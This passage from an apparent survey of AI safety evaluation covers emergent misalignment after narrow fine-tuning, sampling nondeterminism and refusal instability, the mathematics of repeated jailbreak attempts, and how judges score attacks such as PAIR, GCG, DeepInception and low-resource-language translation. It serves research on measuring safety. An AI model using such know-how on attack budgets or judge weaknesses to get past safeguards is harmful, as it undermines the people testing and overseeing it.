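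The training method can matter as much as the data. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the original insecure code in two ways. With adapters, 3.4% of answers were misaligned over four seeds, but with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the rate was only 0.3%. The learning rate and hardware also differed between the two. Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment, since training on bad medical advice this way gave a rate of about 19%.

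Harmless data can also produce misalignment. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets of innocuous but odd answers. They found misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. These rates are about as high as the original GPT-4o result on the 48 pre-registered questions, although the models and tests differ. Secure code is therefore a rather undemanding control, and a 5% rate after training on something strange is weak evidence that the model learned bad intent.

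Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between the number of parameters and $\Delta$ for insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. The insecure-code figure comes from 13 models, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, and they acknowledge that one or two of the largest models could account for the correlation. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their most susceptible model had 14 billion parameters. Their largest had only 70 billion, so they could not test whether something changes above 200 billion.

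The finding that narrow training can make a model behave worse on unrelated subjects holds across model families, sizes and datasets. Training on insecure code has this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a few open models, but often doesn't in other models.

### When the effect appears during training

A test of the final model cannot show whether the misalignment came with the skill or after it. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore saved checkpoints during training and tested each one for both. They measured the skill, writing insecure code, on examples held back from training. If $C_t$ is the security of the model's code at step $t$, the share of the task learned is

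$$\text{progress}_t = \frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{final}}}.$$

They then worked backwards from the end of training to the last checkpoint at which the insecure model was not significantly worse than the secure one, and called that checkpoint safe. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the safe checkpoint was step 8 of 40 with both seeds, and by then the model had learned 93.3% of the task in one run and 100% in the other. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the safe checkpoint. They conclude that the misalignment comes from overtraining and that stopping early can avoid it.

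The DeepSeek-V3.1 result is striking because most of training was still to come and both seeds agreed. Qwen3-235B was less tidy. Its last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed, after 96.6% of the task, and step 12 with the other, after 75.1%. A developer could not take the stopping point from one run and use it for the next. (Anyone repeating the analysis will also want the actual schedule. Schreiber and Goldstein say they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but the safe steps they list for these runs are all multiples of four.)

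A $p$ of at least 0.05 is also weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. Significant differences are harder to detect with less data, so a checkpoint with few usable answers is more likely to pass. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would have passed even at the end of its first run, with a gap of 1.34 points. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes adds further bias, because each extra checkpoint is another chance to pass by luck. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it.

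Schreiber and Goldstein then tried system prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour. When told to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, much closer to the secure model's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in that model. But the early-stopped Qwen3-235B reached 43% to 48% under three such prompts, near the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and well above the secure model's 21% to 27%. The Qwen checkpoint had passed the standard test even though much of the misalignment remained.

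Dubiński and colleagues found the same kind of hidden problem without telling the model to misbehave. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture, using at least three seeds for each proportion. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for each answer in a template resembling the training data. An attempt to replicate the original result with slightly diluted data and only the standard questions would therefore have appeared to fail.

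The late onset doesn't carry over to other training data either. With medical advice, the last safe checkpoint came, on average, after only 39% of the total drop in training loss, and one model had no safe checkpoint. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that, across several datasets, misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but behaved much better, and found none. Overtraining is a reasonable explanation for the insecure-code result in DeepSeek-V3.1, but these findings count against it as a general explanation.

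OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not follow GPT-4o in this way. Instead, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which reduced the gap from 2.38 points to 0.56 while keeping 97.7% of the task performance. (Elsewhere they give GPT-4o's gap on this test as 13.4 percentage points, which would be 1.34 on the ten-point scale.) They tested only one setting on one model, but the result shows that "GPT-4o trained on insecure code" can describe models with very different levels of misalignment.

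### A recovery that depended on answer length

Several teams have reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. At every 25th checkpoint, they asked the model each of the eight standard questions 50 times.

The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. The safe advice seemed to have reversed the misalignment and made the model resistant to further risky advice.

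Then they noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They also report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, though the main text gives less evidence for this than for the renewed misalignment. The experiment covers one main model and mostly one dataset, so the size of the length effect could easily differ elsewhere. Still, a second team using the original unmatched data would probably have reproduced both the rapid recovery and the resistance to renewed misalignment, and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

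Good data appears to help. Askin and colleagues found that aligned examples from almost any of their 12 combinations of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero. But the stronger claim, that a model treated this way is then protected, does not hold.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sign of misalignment inside the model. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's weights change direction sharply at about the time the bad behaviour appears. To measure such turns, let $v_t$ be the adapter's weights at step $t$ and compute

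$$c_t = \cos\left(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\right),$$

which is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse completely. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 of the first round, but it did not line up with the rise in misaligned answers, and in later rounds the measure went up and down whether the model was getting better or worse. For now, anyone who wants to know whether a checkpoint is misaligned has to question it, preferably with more than eight questions.

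## Decoding settings, sampling seeds and repeated attempts

A checkpoint can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next, and the cause may be the testers' settings or the hardware and software running the model. This variation may barely change the average over hundreds of requests but still affect whether the model answers any one of them.

### Temperature and related settings

Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a *logit*. The software turns these scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

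$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that only two first tokens are likely. At temperature 1, the one that begins a refusal has a probability of 90% and the one that begins a compliant answer has 10%, so the odds of refusal are 9 to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 81 to 1, and the compliant token's probability drops to about 1%. Raising the temperature to 2 instead reduces the odds to 3 to 1, and the compliant token's probability rises to 25%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

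Another common setting, top_p, removes the less likely tokens from the draw. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* gives the example of 0.1, which keeps only the tokens that make up the top 10% of the probability. With the two openings above, a top_p of 0.8 at temperature 1 would leave only the refusal. A tester could then draw a thousand answers without seeing the compliant opening, even though its probability before the cutoff is 10%.

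Testers of hosted models are losing control of sampling seeds and decoding settings. OpenAI now lists the seed parameter as deprecated. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature or top_p to a non-default value, so nobody can repeat an older temperature-zero experiment on these models at the same setting.

Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering by default, while Opus 4.8 does not, so a tester who changes only the model's name in a script also turns on reasoning. The limit on output length covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a limit that worked for Opus 4.8 could cut off an answer from Opus 5 before any harmful content appears.

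Providers can also change how an existing model samples tokens. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from three existing models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, carries a watermark. The watermark may be missing from Sonnet 4.6's text when a request changes the temperature, which suggests that it affects token sampling.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, even though there is no random draw. The clearest explanation is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

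Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding $10^{20}$ to 0.1 and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the first step rounds the 0.1 away. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a much smaller rounding difference can change which one has the higher score, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

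Thinking Machines Lab argues that identical requests can get different answers mainly because servers process requests in groups, called *batches*, that vary in size. The software uses different methods for small and large batches, and these add the same numbers in different orders. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Another popular explanation is that the parts of a graphics processor work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. The lab argues that this is not the main cause, since the usual computations give identical results when rerun on identical inputs.

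Thinking Machines Lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

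*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding fixes the random draws, but numerical differences between runs need a separate remedy. These differences also matter above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes how they shift the token probabilities, so the same seed may produce a different token.

*MarginGate* (2026) reports that batching changed the chosen token in 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five open models. Although these rates are low, between 54% and 96% of 256-token answers would contain at least one changed token if the changes were spread evenly.

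Software faults can add to the problem. *AdversariaLLM* compared Llama 3.1 8B's answers to batched requests with its answers to single requests. With a widely used library, the two matched over 256 tokens only 19% of the time. The match rate rose to 71% with AdversariaLLM's own code, which handles prompts of unequal length differently.

Final results change less than the wording does, because different wording often has the same meaning. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the server load and found that the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 maths problems (2.5%).

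Hosted services add another source of variation because two requests may go to machines with different processors or software versions, which can round numbers differently. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. Answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the variation came from batching and how much from routing.

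### Making answers repeatable

People who run their own models can largely prevent a prompt's output from varying with what else is in the batch, but the fixes slow the model down. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 55 seconds on a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes meant to prevent this variation.

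These modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state always get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both answers reach. They varied the batch, the way the server splits up long prompts, and its reuse of earlier results. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, both programs' modes failed some comparisons of every kind. In one vLLM configuration, only 193 of 296 pairs matched when just the batch changed. Different logits don't always produce different text, but a tester can't assume that switching on a "deterministic" mode makes outputs reproducible.

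Qin and colleagues built a system that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models, and used formal verification tools to prove that it meets their definition. It is still slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. *LLM-42* (2026) presents an approach with less overhead for mixed traffic. The server writes answers normally, then checks and repairs only those that need to be repeatable.

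Detent, the newest option, from November 2026, keeps the fast methods but stops the software from switching between them according to the batch. Xin and colleagues report that each token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual with Detent, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the built-in modes. Detent's slowdown is trivial for a safety test on downloadable weights. Testers of a hosted model can't install any of these options, so they have to measure the variation instead.

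### How often a refusal changes

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often such variation changes the label on a response. The study used 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, from AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar set. Each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled all 70,080 responses as refusals, partial answers or compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests that received more than one label.

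| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

These percentages depend on the number of runs. A request that a model refuses 95% of the time has about a 23% chance of getting more than one label in five runs, and a 64% chance in 20 runs. The figures in the last column would keep rising with more runs even if the models did not change.

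These figures also depend on having three labels. An ASR uses only two, and many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. Over all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals.

Some changes come from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests, and the judge still gave mixed labels to nine of those. So the judge alone caused at least nine of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at that temperature. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the 81, though the requests with identical responses may not be typical. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of the 643 requests with identical responses. Larsen had left the judge at its default temperature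 of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

Instability was heavily concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share the most common label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. No model had more than about 125 unstable requests in total, so the 100 on copyright probably make up most of them. (Hacking and misinformation add another 32, which takes the sum past 125. Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, so some requests may be in more than one.)

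Larsen suggests that models have not clearly learned whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Results would probably vary less on a test set without such requests, and much more on one made up mostly of them. If a quarter of refusals are unstable overall, that is therefore less reason to doubt a result about bomb-making instructions than one about copyrighted text.

Larsen also estimated how many responses a tester needs for each request. For Llama at temperature zero, a single response matched the majority label of all five seeds 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, the figure was 90.3% with one response and 94.8% with three. These figures are slightly inflated because the majority includes the sampled responses. They matter most when testing how a model handles particular requests. To estimate the average rate, it is usually better to spend the same effort on more requests.

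### Ten verdicts instead of one

Monteuuis and colleagues studied jailbreaks rather than plain requests. They ran four attacks against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five seeds. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Most researchers accept a single harmful verdict as a success. Monteuuis and colleagues collected up to ten verdicts $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each 1 for harmful and 0 for safe, and counted a success only if all of them were harmful:

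$$\text{success} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j.$$

Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks did not change.

The drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero, even though the models under attack were still sampling at random. The ten verdicts therefore seem to concern one stored response, and the drop probably shows how often the judge's verdicts on the same response differ, rather than that jailbreaks work only some of the time.

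Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row is a stricter definition of success than requiring one, so it doesn't show that a single verdict exaggerates success, as Monteuuis and colleagues argue it does. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing the ten-verdict test ($0.9^{10}$), and a clearly harmful response can fail it because of a single wrong verdict. Running the judge at temperature zero removes most of the noise without changing the definition, although it can't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

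The paper is inconsistent about the effect of judge temperature. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, while its results section says that this lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The results section is more convincing because it includes an example, in which the ASR of an attack called Crescendo fell from 86% to 32% with ten verdicts required.

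The size of the test set is also unclear. The results section mentions ten requests, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are calculated for 1,000. Ten is much more likely, because the requests come from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful ones. With five seeds, that makes 50 runs per condition, so each run changes the result by two percentage points. The direction of the main effect is probably right, but the exact sizes could easily change with a different set of ten requests.

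### Single requests and averages

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the tested model's temperature matters. Larsen found that a higher temperature makes refusals much less stable. Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that papers need not report the temperature.

Both findings can be true because one concerns single requests and the other concerns averages. Imagine a model that always refuses 90 of 100 requests and, at temperature 1, complies with each of the other ten half the time. Every run produces about five harmful answers, so the ASR stays near 5%, but they come from different requests each time. At temperature zero, each of the ten settles on one answer. If half of them settle on compliance, the ASR is 5% again. In Larsen's data, the compliance rate was actually lowest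 at temperature 1, at 3.0%, even though labels changed most often there. (Larsen thinks some of those responses may simply have been too incoherent to help anyone.)

This works only when each request gets a single response. If the imaginary model gets ten attempts per request at temperature 1, nearly all of the ten borderline requests will produce a harmful answer at least once, which doubles the ASR to 10%. At temperature zero the ASR stays near 5%, because every attempt gives almost the same response. The advice to leave out the temperature is therefore wrong for any attack that makes repeated attempts, and an unexplained change of 18 points matters for single-attempt attacks too.

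### What a larger attempt budget does

Suppose each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with repeated attempts, even when the per-attempt success rate $p$ is small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. It has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and about a 98% chance in 400, even though neither the attack nor the model has changed.

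Real requests are not all equally hard. If request $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the expected ASR with a budget of $K$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

Two attacks that both succeed on 10% of single attempts can have different ASRs after repeated attempts. If the first attack has the same 10% chance on every request, ten attempts give an ASR of $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If the second never succeeds on half of the requests and has a 20% chance on the other half, ten attempts give $\tfrac12(1-0.8^{10})$, or 45%. As the number of attempts grows, the first attack's ASR approaches 100% and the second's approaches 50%.

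For a given average success rate, the ASR after several attempts is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed. Putting the average into the simple formula overestimates the effect of more attempts whenever some requests are more likely to succeed than others, sometimes by a lot. In Larsen's study, about 6% of all responses complied. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, about 72% would have received at least one compliant response in 20 runs. The actual figure was 13%, or 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Those 454 needed a median of about two attempts to get a compliant response.

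*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with these differences by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then

$$1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+K)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, the average is again 10%, but most requests are very hard and a few are very easy, and ten attempts give only 26%. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, the method can predict the ASR after 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. Such predictions need care, because a beta curve implies that every request gives way eventually. If some requests never do, the prediction will be too high for large budgets.

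A team that has already drawn many responses doesn't need to assume a curve. If a request has $M$ stored responses, of which $s$ are harmful, the chance that a random selection of $N$ contains at least one harmful response is

$$1-\binom{M-s}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

If two of 20 responses are harmful, for instance, an attack with a budget of ten attempts would succeed 76% of the time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this probability over all requests. One set of stored responses can then give the ASR for every budget up to $M$, so readers can compare attacks that had different budgets in the original papers.

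Attempt counts can mislead when the attempts are not really separate. In one test described in *Depth, Not Breadth*, an attack sent the same prompt 100 times to a model at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Only the effects of batching could make the responses differ, so the 100 attempts amounted to little more than one. As a check, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio in its main tests was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a new response.

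More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* considers a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as harmful. If the errors are independent, an attack that never works will seem to succeed on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each. An error rate that hardly matters with one attempt can therefore account for most of the measured success rate with 50. Checking the judge on a sample of single responses won't reveal this unless someone also calculates how the errors add up over repeated attempts.

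### One success or reliable success

Whether one success in many attempts should count depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions can keep trying until the model gives them, so the right measure is the attack success rate (ASR) within the number of attempts that person could realistically make. Thousands of attempts are easy with downloaded weights, but on a hosted service the provider may notice them and close the account. The attacker must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which isn't always easy for someone who lacks the knowledge.

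Consistent success matters more when a person publishes a prompt for others to use once, or when a program needs a harmful answer at every step of a long task. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, all $K$ succeed with probability $p^K$. To measure this, the harness has to generate a new response for each attempt, because judging one response ten times measures only the judge's consistency. For an ordinary user who asks once and accepts the answer, the single-attempt success rate is enough.

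These measures can give opposite answers. Suppose one attack works half the time on every request, while another always works on half of the requests and never on the rest. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 50%. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the first attack scores 99.9% and the second 50%. If all ten must succeed, the first scores 0.1% and the second still scores 50%. (Even with the same definition of success, a different budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks.)

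A similar question arises when researchers try several versions of an attack and publish the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) accepts that the best version's ASR is useful for showing the strongest single configuration found. But that figure doesn't show how much searching it took to find that configuration. It can also understate the danger, since different versions may work on different requests. If, out of 100 requests, one version works on requests 1 to 30 and another on requests 21 to 50, the best ASR is 30%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on 50 requests.

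The number of attempts reported for an attack can leave out most of the work. In the experiments by Monteuuis and colleagues, one attack could try up to 10,000 altered versions of a request while looking for a prompt that worked. Reporting only whether the judge then gave the result one verdict or ten would omit that search. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the resources used to find a prompt separately from those used to draw responses with it, and measures both in queries, time and computation. The GCG attack uses most of its resources on the search, while an attack that keeps resampling small variations uses most of them on responses, so a budget of 100 responses can mean very different amounts of work.

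## How the judge decides what counts as a success

Two teams can grade the same stored responses and report very different attack success rates (ASRs) if they define success differently. Even teams that agree on a definition may use judges that make different mistakes.

### What counts as success

Maple and colleagues list three definitions of success that researchers use: the model does not explicitly refuse, it makes a substantive attempt to respond, or its response fulfils the harmful aim of the request. They give these differing definitions as one reason they could not reproduce some published success rates.

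Suppose an attack sends a model three different requests for phishing emails. The model translates the first request into another language instead of answering it. For the second, it writes a few vague sentences about what phishing emails look like, which is an attempt but would fool nobody. For the third, it writes an email that a bank's customer might believe. The ASR is 100% under the loosest definition, which counts even the translation, 67% if an attempt is enough, and 33% if the email has to be convincing.

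Different definitions of success can be reasonable for different purposes. A developer checking whether refusal training holds up may want to count incompetent attempts as successes, since a more capable model might do better. Someone estimating the danger to the public needs to know whether the answers would work. Whether an answer is useful also depends on the type of harm. Instructions for building a weapon have to be correct to be dangerous, but a defamatory article can do damage once someone publishes it. Maple and colleagues therefore allow complete, reusable text to count as practical help in categories such as hate and defamation, even if it contains no instructions.

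### Keywords, classifiers, rubrics and people

The simplest judge is a program that searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. It always gives the same response the same label, but it checks only the wording, not whether the response is helpful, so gibberish counts as a success. It can also miss real successes, because a model may apologise and then supply everything the user asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of a persuasion attack in which keyword matching gave an ASR of zero on every model, while another judge gave rates as high as 43%.

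A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and it tends to fail on responses unlike those examples. One classifier that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss flagged responses that contained no words, only the markers that software uses for an unknown token or the end of a text.

Other researchers give a general-purpose language model the request, the response and a *rubric* (written grading instructions). The labels depend on the rubric, the model that applies it and, at temperatures above zero, chance. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

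Researchers usually check automated judges against people, who sometimes disagree with each other. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts labelled 100 responses with 95% agreement, and GPT-4 agreed with them 88% of the time. The experiments nevertheless used Llama Guard as the judge, because it flagged the fewest harmless responses and anyone can download it.

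For the MLCommons benchmark, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, and one person then labelled the remaining 819. The nine reviewers agreed more closely on whether a response was unsafe than on what was wrong with it. Their inter-rater reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe, but 0.54 for whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help.

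### StrongREJECT and the empty jailbreaks

Many early jailbreak papers reported success rates close to 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues argued that these rates were often greatly exaggerated. One paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and printed the opening of what looked like bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried the attack and read the full responses, they found nothing usable.

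Their own judge is a language model that answers three questions. Does the response refuse ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$)? How specific is it, and how convincing, each on a scale from 1 to 5? With $s$ for specific and $c$ for convincing, rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and taking the average gives

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. A fairly specific but unconvincing answer, with $s = 4$ and $c = 2$, scores 0.5.

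To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks and took the median rating for each response. The table shows some of the judges' average distance from the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well their rankings of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
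| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching inflated the scores, but the negative correlation is a worse problem because it means the judge tended to rank worse attacks above better ones. If the judge had inflated every score equally, readers could still have trusted its ranking.

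To test whether jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, Souly and colleagues ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so an attack could affect only the quality of its answers. The attacks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and the same attacks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A judge that looks only for refusals would therefore count these attacks as successes even when the answers are poor.

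StrongREJECT matches the human ratings closely partly because Souly and colleagues designed both around usefulness to an attacker. They still found that some jailbreaks worked well. When they picked the most effective of the 37 attacks for each request, the average scores were 0.95 to 0.99 on three models that were current at the time.

### Eight attacks under three judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen et al., October 2026) tested how much the choice of judge still matters. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same 50 AdvBench requests, so each attack had 150 chances to succeed. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over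 the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR (a second model revises the prompt) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
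| ICA (harmful example answers) | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| Mean | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

The attack at the top of the table translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. It ranks first under keyword scoring and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword scoring counts these as successes because they contain no refusal, but they give no help either, so the 96% overstates harm.

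For the other attacks, it is harder to tell which judge is right. The classifier gave DeepInception zero but the translation attack 62.7%, so it was not simply stricter than the rubric judge. Keyword matching did not always give the highest success rate. PAP scored 100% on Vicuna with the rubric and 92% with keywords, so for at least four requests the rubric judge counted a response as a success even though it contained a refusal phrase.

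That 100% is itself somewhat suspect. Vicuna, a small and early open model, also averaged a perfect 1.0, which requires full marks for specificity and persuasiveness on all 50 requests. Under the rubric, the judge is supposed to choose the higher score when unsure. Qwen3-30B, the final judge, had also written the persuasive prompts, so it was not independent of the attack.

In a second experiment on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues changed how many attempts each attack got and graded the results with the rubric judge. Under the original budgets, DeepInception got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five revisions each and succeeded on 64%. The researchers then gave DeepInception five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five revisions. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Because the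 change affected both the number of responses and the way rewriting searches, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

The third experiment used no attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 requests in its original wording to Llama 2 100 times, at their software's default temperature. With one response per request, all three judges had given the model an ASR of zero. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. Some of the responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

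If the rubric judge graded all 100 responses to each request, wrongly flagging 0.7% of harmless responses would be enough to produce a 50% ASR. But a manual review put the ASR at about 42%, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the judge on the requests the judge had counted as successes. Although the review was informal and used one person's own idea of success, it suggests that much of the 50% was real and that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

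The study has no independent human labels for the main results, so nobody can count each judge's mistakes. For attacks with several responses per request, the keyword test counted a success if any response lacked a refusal phrase, the rubric judge took the highest score, and the classifier graded one response that a separate scoring model had picked. The paper states that all the judges drew on the same set of responses, but the thesis behind it does not fully specify which responses each judge received.

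Selection could therefore explain part of the gap between columns for the translation attack, PAP, PAIR and rewriting. It can't explain DeepInception's 66%, 0% and 37%, because that attack produced only one response per request. Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, on three small models, and don't claim statistical significance. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the attacks in the middle of the table could easily change in a second run.

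### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues set out when comparing two ASRs supports a conclusion about which attack is stronger or which model is safer. They treat each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on a definition of success, a population of harmful requests and a set of conditions, such as what the attacker can see and how many attempts count. The comparison is justified if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each ASR estimates its own probability accurately.

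Attack success rates often can't be compared, even with a perfect judge, because they measure different things. One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. But it had sampled 392 responses per request for its own attack, under many decoding settings, and only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

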